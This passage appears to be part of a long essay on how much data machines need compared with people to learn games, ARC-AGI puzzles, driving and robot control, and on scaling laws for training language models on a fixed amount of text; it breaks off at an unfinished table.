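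It's hard to say how this compares with people. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps of real play, and notes that experienced players need about 20 minutes. Because those players already know how to find diamonds, a fair comparison would time beginners and count whatever they learn from friends and videos. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, so Dreamer 4 is efficient mainly compared with other machines.

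### Does imagined play count?

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that sensory data explains human efficiency, also objects to counting only real play. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns, even if someone showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head". He adds that people who are imagining a game have mostly stopped paying attention to their surroundings, so their imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it as a machine's does.

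Counting this practice would raise DQN's total from 924 hours to about 8,300, because DQN reused each frame about eight more times during training. In some of its robot-control tests, EfficientZero V2 simulated 32 states before each action, which adds over 3 million simulated steps to 100,000 real ones.

One reply is that imagined play adds no new information about the game. Everything the simulator gets right came from real frames or from the network's design, which is why it can't generate the reward in Freeway. If the question is how much contact with the world a learner needs, only the real frames count. Byrnes accepts that question for an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power, but he thinks it is the wrong one for comparing machines with people.

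Another reply is that brains may do something similar. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experience, and people might also run quick simulations without being aware of them. Byrnes finds it implausible that the brain runs huge numbers of unconscious simulations much faster than real time. If he is right, EfficientZero V2 doesn't learn the way people do. Its results still show that two hours of Atari contain enough information for a learner that starts with almost no knowledge to reach the professional's level in 15 of the 26 games.

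### New games for language models

The agents described so far either started with no prior knowledge or used assumptions written by hand. A pretrained language model's training text covers keys, doors and monsters, and the model might pick up the rest by in-context learning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 games from the same family as EMPA's. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. None of them trained on the games, which 32 people had learned in a brain scanner.

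The researchers compared the distributions of how many steps people and machines took to first win a level, using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28. EMPA scored 0.49, DDQN 3.07 and EfficientZero V2 3.22. The reasoning models therefore needed about as much play as people did, while the agents trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more.

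This measure covers only the levels that a player won. The models solved between 11% and 65% of levels, while people solved 75% with only 60 seconds for each. The models also had some help, since they received the positions of objects as text and the main instructions included general hints about how such games work. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models kept repeating their first winning route, even after describing a shorter one.

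When a game's rules are familiar, a model's score may reflect what it already knew as well as what it learned. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 20 text games with strange rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five or ten attempts at each game. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2. The best human player on each game averaged 84.3, and the top five averaged 75.1.

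Over all attempts, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the top human players averaged 53.5. Choosing the best people after the fact favours the human side, so the strongest models are probably better than a typical player on this test. The top players improved faster, by 7.3 points an attempt compared with 5.2 for Opus 5.5, but the top five as a group improved by only 4.6. People tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less, while models sometimes stopped exploring once they found a strategy that partly worked.

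*DiG-bench* (2026) found a larger gap between people and models on games designed to make discovery difficult. For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt. With the best model chosen separately for each game, models beat 57 of the 70, but only 9 of the 20 hardest. Again, this compares the best people with the best models. ARC-AGI-3, covered in the next section, tests similar abilities with visual games.

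Together with EMPA, these results suggest that much of a person's speed in learning a new game comes from general knowledge, and that a network can get enough of that knowledge from text. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs little play because it was already trained on far more text than any person could read, so its learning is still inefficient, but at an earlier stage.

### What evolution could have supplied

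People learn some of what they know about games from experience, such as that keys open doors. But Dubey and colleagues point out that the expectations that mattered most in their game also appear earliest in life. Babies treat objects as connected and separate from their surroundings by about two months. They start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that evolution supplied the most general expectations, though even a two-month-old has had hundreds of hours of visual experience to learn from.

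The genome has even less room for such knowledge than Patel allowed. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is one byte for each of about 3 billion base pairs. But a base pair has only four possible values, so it needs only 2 bits, and the whole genome takes up about 750 megabytes. By Patel's figure of 100 trillion connections in the brain, that is one bit for every 17,000 connections.

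The genome could still hold assumptions like EMPA's, which are a short list of concepts such as objects, contact and goals. It is harder to get a brain to find those objects in the signals from the eyes, a task EMPA did not have to perform.

Evolution might instead have given humans a better way of learning. The Atari results show how much a better learning method can help, because agents developed since DQN score higher on Frostbite without being given any information about igloos or ice. These results don't show that the brain uses any of the same methods.

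A third possibility is that evolution mainly supplied reward functions, the built-in drives that determine what a learner seeks out. Patel mentions Adam Marblestone's argument that these were evolution's more important discovery. Games offer some support, because a drive such as curiosity takes little information to specify and can make a big difference. In Dubey and colleagues' small game, a standard agent rewarded only for finishing hadn't come close after 10 million steps, while one also rewarded for curiosity finished in about 4 million. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random actions, EMPA failed badly in many games. But the curious agent needed over a thousand times as many key presses as people, so curiosity can't be the whole explanation.

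## Solving puzzles whose rules are new

Even an unfamiliar video game usually contains things a player recognizes, such as a ladder or a key. The designers of the ARC-AGI tests try to leave such things out. François Chollet introduced the first version in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* to test how efficiently a system learns a new skill.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. *EasyARC* (2025) reports 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles in the original set. The rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as basic geometry and the expectation that things hold together as objects.

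### A worked puzzle

In an invented example, the first starting grid has a single red cell in a corner and a blue square outline, three cells wide, around an empty cell. In the result, the empty cell has turned red and nothing else has changed. The second pair has a green outline and a stray yellow cell, and the middle of the outline turns yellow.

The rule "paint the middle red" fits the first pair but not the second. "Paint the middle the colour of the stray cell" fits both. The test grid has a stray purple cell and an outline six cells wide and four tall, with eight empty cells inside it. Both examples are consistent with painting one cell or all eight. Most people would paint all eight, because they see an outline as a container and its inside as one region. The puzzle is solvable from two examples only because the solver and the designer share that prior.

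Language models usually receive the grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. A person sees an object's outline at a glance, while a model has to work out which digits in different rows belong to the same object.

### Scores on the first two versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, runs yearly contests on these puzzles. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which may have several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

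The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and reports 100% solvability. That means every puzzle is solvable by some people, which is a weaker claim than that a typical person solves them all.

| System | Version | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | 1 | about 20% | – |
| 2024 contest, best score | 1 | 53.5% | – |
| 2025 contest winner | 2 | 24% | $0.20 |
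| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2026 contest winner | 2 | 91.25% | – |

The 2025 contest figures come from ARC Prize, and Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026) relays the foundation's figures for Claude. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the foundation's 85% mark for the grand prize, in results announced on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with a system called Fields Model. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

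### How machines solve them

The 2020 winner used brute force, combining handwritten operations into huge numbers of small programs and keeping those that fitted the examples. Case and Danger refine this approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their solver, which contains no neural network, searches for the programs that describe a puzzle most compactly, guided by built-in detectors for things like objects. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

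Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as training data and model size grew enormously. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first to do well. A reasoning model can write down a possible rule, try it on each example, and start again if the rule fails. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that models without this step can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. These models may also do poorly because they have to commit to the first cell of their answer before testing any rule.

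Test-time training goes further and changes the network's parameters for each puzzle. A common version works like this:

1. Take the puzzle's solved examples, hide the answer to one, and have the network produce it from the others.
2. Make more practice problems by rotating or mirroring all the grids together, or by swapping colours throughout.
3. Train the network briefly on these problems.
4. Solve the real test grid, then discard the changes.

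A puzzle with three examples gives 24 practice problems, because any one of the three answers can be hidden and the puzzle can be rotated or reflected into eight orientations. Changing the colours gives more. Rotating a puzzle about falling objects by 90 degrees makes them fall sideways in every grid, so the new puzzle still has a consistent rule.

This technique produced the 53.5% score in 2024. The 2025 winners also used it, on a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on artificially generated puzzles. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites findings that such temporary changes beat plain in-context learning on ARC-like puzzles. The network learns more from the same few examples by training on them, but the changes are discarded before the next puzzle.

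Some networks do without language pretraining altogether. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time. It keeps two sets of numbers, roughly a scratchpad $z_L$ and a draft answer $z_H$, and updates them with the same small network $f$:

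$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\; z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle. The model updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle, so it performs many steps of calculation with very few parameters. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two separate networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). The predecessor learned from only about 1,000 examples.

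*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as pictures. Its network turns one image into another and learns a separate list of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule. The network does about as well as other recent methods and is orders of magnitude smaller than most language models used for ARC. So language models struggled at least partly because they lacked a good way to process grids, which a small network can get from its design.

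These small networks are the best evidence from ARC that solving such puzzles doesn't require training on trillions of words. But the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell from 45% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which shows how narrow its skill was. The method has improved since. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

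### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver gets no solved examples. It plays a game on a 64 by 64 grid using up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. It has to find out what these controls do and what counts as winning. The designers banned letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, so there are no pictures of keys or doors to hint at the goal. They also rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

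The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the model's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

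The result is hard to convert into a ratio of sample efficiency, because it mixes how far a model gets with how fast. A model that finishes all five levels at half the human efficiency scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. The foundation also stops official runs at five times the human median, so a low score could mean that the model would have needed ten times as many actions or that it would never have finished.

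About 500 members of the public set the human baseline. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly. The July figure below comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the August figure comes from Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

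| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

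TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in about two months. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

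The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking two moves ago without having to write it down. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays the complaint that rivals can't use OpenAI's adapter, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since made a similar jump with its own adapter.

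In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own simulators and planning programs. In one maze game it added a program for combat and another for predicting where the guards would walk. EMPA's designers had to give it a language for describing a game's rules, whereas Astra made up its own.

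### How new are the puzzles to the machine?

The test puzzles are new, but a model may have trained on many similar ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles written as digits, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. It adds that a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, millions of times.

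Such training teaches the model which rules are likely and how to test them, much as practice episodes helped networks learn handwritten characters, but it doesn't reveal the answer to a new puzzle. So a high score on ARC-AGI-2 does show learning from a few examples, but by a system that may have had far more practice with that kind of puzzle than any person. Under Chollet's accounting, much of this practice would count as a head start. People have their own head start from handling containers and watching things fall, but it didn't include puzzles about coloured grids.

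The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain this way. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, and preparing for particular games transfers poorly. One harness developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. This poor transfer is also a reason to discount the 99% that Zeng and colleagues report from their own test of their harness on the public games. Astra did well on nearly all of the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models, so a few games that happened to resemble familiar ones can't account for its score.

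OpenAI may still have trained Astra on many invented games of the same general type. The foundation can keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and Astra came out more than five months after the test. Preparing for the format clearly helps. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that had to run offline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics processor and nine hours.

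Astra also cost much more per game than the human players. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished, and they spent about ten minutes on each. The scoring ignores any thinking between moves, the kind of omission Byrnes objected to in counts of real play. But a model that considers a thousand possible rules after each move still has to choose moves that reveal which rule is right, and Astra needed about half as many moves as people did. Its high cost is a reason to doubt that it learns the way people do, but not to doubt that it learned from little data.

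Researchers disagree about how much of the models' trouble came from seeing the grid. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* says that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The foundation argues that perception wasn't the limit, since Claude Opus 4.6 could play a game well in the same format once it had the right harness. That argument isn't conclusive, because a harness can help a model both pick out objects and plan. If perception was a large part of the problem, the early scores understated how well the models could learn a rule once they had seen what was on the screen.

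Together, the results show that the best machines can now learn the rules of a short, self-contained game from no more experience *of that game* than people need. They don't show that the machines needed less experience overall. ARC Prize also cautions that its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people learn elsewhere.

### The same rule in a strange alphabet

A simpler test is whether a solver can apply a rule it already knows to unfamiliar symbols. For example, if "ab" changes to "ac", then "gh" should change to "gi", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In the 2025 study *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Claire Stevenson and colleagues from Amsterdam and the Santa Fe Institute gave puzzles like this to children aged 7 to 9, adults and four AI models. They then repeated the puzzles with the Greek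 alphabet and with an invented alphabet of symbols.

In the symbol alphabet, the children got 67% right on average, better than they did with familiar letters. The models' accuracy sometimes fell below 20%. The University of Amsterdam announcement gives a headline figure of 34% for AI, but it names only ChatGPT among the four models and does not specify the version. Stevenson concluded that even young children understand an alphabet as an ordered sequence, while the models mostly recognized patterns in familiar settings.

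This is good evidence that those models could get "gi" right without a general idea of "the next one along". A child who has that idea only needs to learn the order of the new symbols. The result is weaker evidence about current models, since the study came out before any of the ARC-AGI-3 scores above. Astra had to work out what unfamiliar symbols did without being told their order, which looks harder than moving one place along a list. But a system can do well on a hard test and still fail an easier one of a different kind, so it would be worth testing Astra on the children's puzzles with newly invented alphabets.

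## Learning to drive and to handle objects

A program learning a game can restart after a mistake, but a mistake in a real car can injure people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A slow learner might need a few dozen. Companies that build self-driving cars report their experience in millions or billions of miles.

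### Miles driven and miles learned from

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. Tesla's total is far larger but measures something else. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes while the car's owner watches the road, ready to take over. Tesla's dashboard passed 18.0 billion such miles in late November 2026, 7.17 billion of them in cities, as Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports. Tesla counts its driverless taxis separately, and they had reached only about 6 million miles. (A claim of over 10 million followed in early December, but UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that it may include supervised rides.)

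None of these totals is an amount of training data. Waymo's cars could drive before they covered the first of their 271.3 million driverless miles. Tesla's counter uses the trip distance and driving mode that cars report when they park, so it measures how far people drove with the system on. Tesla may have trained on video from many of those miles, but the counter doesn't show how many.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained networks on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. They excluded autonomous driving to keep the quality of the examples high. They cut the recordings into overlapping pieces, which gave 541 million training examples. In each example, the network receives five seconds of traffic and predicts how up to eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds.

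The table compares these amounts with the teenager's 20 hours and with the roughly 93,000 hours she has been awake by age 16. To convert miles to hours, it uses the study's average speed of 12.5 miles an hour for Waymo's service miles and an assumed 30 miles an hour for Tesla's.

| What is counted | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in Waymo's study | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 5 times |
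| Waymo's driverless service | 22 million | 1.1 million times | 230 times |
| Tesla's supervised driving | 600 million | 30 million times | 6,400 times |

Patel says that even with 16 years of physical experience included, the teenager needs at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo's and Tesla's systems. Measured in hours, the ratio is that large only for Tesla's fleet total, and only if Tesla learned from every mile. For the data that Waymo's researchers trained on, the ratio is 5. That is probably too low for a finished product, because these were research models and were given the positions of cars and pedestrians instead of having to find them in camera images. Waymo doesn't say how much data its production system has used. The public figures only narrow the ratio to somewhere between 5 and several thousand.

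Including simulated driving widens the range further. Waymo (2023) reported tens of millions of miles on public roads over the previous decade and tens of billions in its simulator. The dispute over whether to count the simulated miles is the same as the one over AlphaZero's 40 million games.

By the time of the 2023 figure, Waymo had already driven over a million miles with nobody at the wheel, so tens of millions of real miles had been enough to start a driverless service. Tesla's count of driverless miles starts in January 2026, by which time its owners had driven about 7.3 billion supervised miles, going by the yearly totals in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). That is at least seventy times as many. The companies use different sensors and took different routes to market, so the ratio doesn't measure which one learns better, but it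 shows that a fleet's mileage is a poor guide to the minimum needed. Elon Musk has said, according to Teslarati, that safe unsupervised driving at scale may need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. That is a forecast about rare situations, and nobody has measured such a threshold. Tesla's fleet now adds a billion miles in a little over three weeks, and most of those miles must be close repeats of roads and situations it has already recorded many times.

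### How good a driver the data bought

The ratios above also don't measure how well each learner ends up driving. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than the average human driver on similar streets. The 95% figure means about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used crash reports that the US government requires and publishes. The human benchmark comes from police records, excludes freeways, and gives extra weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% that go unreported to police. These choices could change the result, but they seem unlikely to produce a twentyfold difference in serious crashes, where Waymo didn't adjust for unreported cases.

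Waymo's data produced a driver that crashes much less than the average adult on the roads where Waymo operates. The average adult has also practiced for far more than the teenager's 20 hours. Someone who has driven an hour a day for twenty years has 7,300 hours of practice. The study's 447,000 hours is about 60 times that, compared with 22,000 times the teenager's practice. Even this comparison doesn't match skill levels, because another twenty years of driving wouldn't lower most people's crash rates to Waymo's.

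Tesla's record is harder to use for comparing learners, mainly because a person was watching and could step in, so the collision rate measures the network and the driver together. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 2.0 million when people drove Teslas themselves with active safety features. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman concluded that none of the headline claims in the November 2025 edition of Tesla's report stood up to scrutiny.

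The driverless taxis are a better test of the network, but there is much less data on them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla counted no injuries in its first report on them, which covered 3.1 million miles up to October 18, 2026, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If the estimate is right, human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash only about once in 9,000 tries. The absence of serious injuries is very weak evidence, because at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would also have had fewer than one. The service's earlier record looked worse, with 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to mid-January (Fortune, 2026), but that count of crashes can't be compared directly with Tesla's count of injuries.

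### Is the car's network too small?

The essayist who corrected LeCun's estimate of a child's visual data instead argues that self-driving cars need more miles of practice than a teenager because their networks have to be small enough to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if the memory holds nothing else. The servers that run a large language model typically have about 70 times as much memory. If each connection between brain cells counts as a parameter, the teenager's brain is several thousand times larger than any network that would fit on Tesla's computer.

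Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss, as the next section explains. On this argument, a company that can't enlarge the network needs more miles of driving data. Each onboard computer also limits how reliable the car can become, and only better hardware would raise that limit. The world models that Waymo and Tesla train in can be as large as a datacentre allows, so the problem isn't a lack of simulators.

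This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from driving research so far doesn't favour it as the main constraint. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and worked out the best size for each training budget. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect this is because a model needs a lot of driving data to cover the less common situations. Tesla's 32 billion parameters are about 270 times as many as their largest model has.

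The best size does grow with the budget. If $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the best number of parameters and $D$ the best number of training examples, their fits give

$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. If the first formula holds far beyond the tested range, compute would have to grow several thousandfold before the best network became too large for Tesla's computer. A network that also has to interpret raw camera images would need to be larger and might reach that limit much sooner.

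This reply is incomplete, though, because the study was about which network size makes the best use of *compute*. A much larger network might still learn from fewer miles. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) gives more relevant evidence from a test on Waymo's open dataset. It reports that, with this much data and an ordinary training method, doubling the number of parameters beyond a certain size improved accuracy on the training data by only 2%. The network also began to overfit, which means fitting accidents of its training examples.

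Tesla is now running something close to a test of the size argument. It describes version 15 of FSD as having roughly ten times more parameters than earlier builds, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). If size has been the main limit, the new version should be much better without a matching rise in data. But Tesla also describes version 15 as a new architecture with seven lines of improvement at once, so a jump in skill wouldn't show which change caused it.

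### Eighteen years, then thirty hours

Steven Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair, because the teenager also has her life experience. He proposes a fairer comparison, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Even then, Byrnes says, no known algorithm would drive at a human level. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

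He rejects two objections he expects: that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer, and that training it would cost too much. The essayist maintains the first objection. He agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, particularly for building a world model that carries over to new places, but he doubts that they would make the job easy. He gives a 60% chance that existing methods, scaled up to need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

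The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because two years of round-the-clock driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice. Even the optimistic bet leaves most of the gap in practice time open. The limits of onboard computers also don't explain why nobody has shown a machine passing Byrnes's test, since a network too large for a car could still take it in a realistic simulator, connected to a datacentre, with its driving practice capped at 30 hours. The cost of training is a better explanation. The lack of a demonstration is good evidence that something can't yet be done if the experiment is cheap, but weaker evidence if it is very expensive, especially when companies already have another method that works.

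Byrnes's test seems the right one for sample efficiency, because it gives the machine a comparable head start and then measures how much driving practice it needs. It also shows that life experience doesn't fully explain how quickly a teenager learns to drive. The teenager must also have some way to turn years of walking, cycling and sitting in the passenger seat into driving skill, and a machine with the same experience would need one too.

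### Operating a robot arm

A robot arm bolted to a bench can be wired to a computer of any size, so limits on network size can't explain why it needs more training data than a person. Patel says that a person can learn to control any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, but that robots' own networks still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

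He cites no source for either figure, but the comparison is useful because the person and the network use the same motors and gripper. If she can fold a shirt with the arm, then the arm is capable of folding shirts, and the network lacks the ability to control it.

Her few hours are still a poor measure of how fast people learn to handle objects, because she already knows how to fold a shirt, what cloth does when someone lifts it by a corner, and how to notice that it is slipping. She only has to learn how her movements control the arm. The millions of hours are a total for the whole field, spread over many robots and tasks. One million hours is already about eleven times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. But the total doesn't show how many demonstrations a robot that had learned other tasks would need to learn one more, which is the number to compare with her few hours. That number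 would also depend on the conditions, since picking up the same cup from the same spot on a table takes much less generalization than clearing up a stranger's kitchen.

Robot demonstrations are laborious to collect because somebody usually has to operate the robot. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that driving has an advantage, since a car with sensors also records how everyone around it drives. Their recordings contain plenty of other drivers' manoeuvres for a network to learn from. The closest equivalent for a robot arm is video of people using their hands, and many researchers are trying to pretrain on it. Dreamer 4 is an encouraging precedent because it needed few recorded key presses to learn from Minecraft videos. But a key press does the same thing every time, while the right grip depends on an object's weight and friction, which video doesn't show directly.

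The Waymo study includes a small experiment on whether pretraining reduces how much a network has to learn afterwards. Baniodeh and colleagues had pretrained networks to predict the movements of everyone in a scene, and they fine-tuned these networks to drive one car along a given route. Every network got the same amount of fine-tuning, about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the smallest. Each then drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

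The networks with more pretraining failed less often, and failures fell smoothly as pretraining compute rose, so pretraining did help the networks learn more from the same short lesson. However, the setting was about as favourable as possible. The car being driven had been one of the road users in the pretraining data, so only following a route was new. The result supports the idea that a pretrained robot would need fewer demonstrations for a task close to ones it has seen, such as moving a different cup on the same table. It gives little reason to expect the same saving with an unfamiliar gripper, a new kind of material, or the open-ended tasks where Patel says robots still fail.

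## Training on a fixed amount of text with more compute

Developers of language models have already used much of the good text that exists. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. A developer who can't get more text can still use more compute by training a larger network, repeating the same text, or training several networks on it. If these methods worked well enough, compute could substitute for the extra data that machines need compared with people.

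### What a larger network can save

Researchers predict a network's loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the first term, $E$, as the loss that no model can get below, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

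The law makes it possible to work out how much data a larger network saves. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. At the best split, making the network 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which means that

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The parameter term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by that amount before the loss is back where it started. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that now gives the same loss, then

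$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result depends only on the two exponents. In 2024, other researchers corrected an error in the original fit, but the correction makes little difference here.

| Constants | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
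|---|---|---|---|---|
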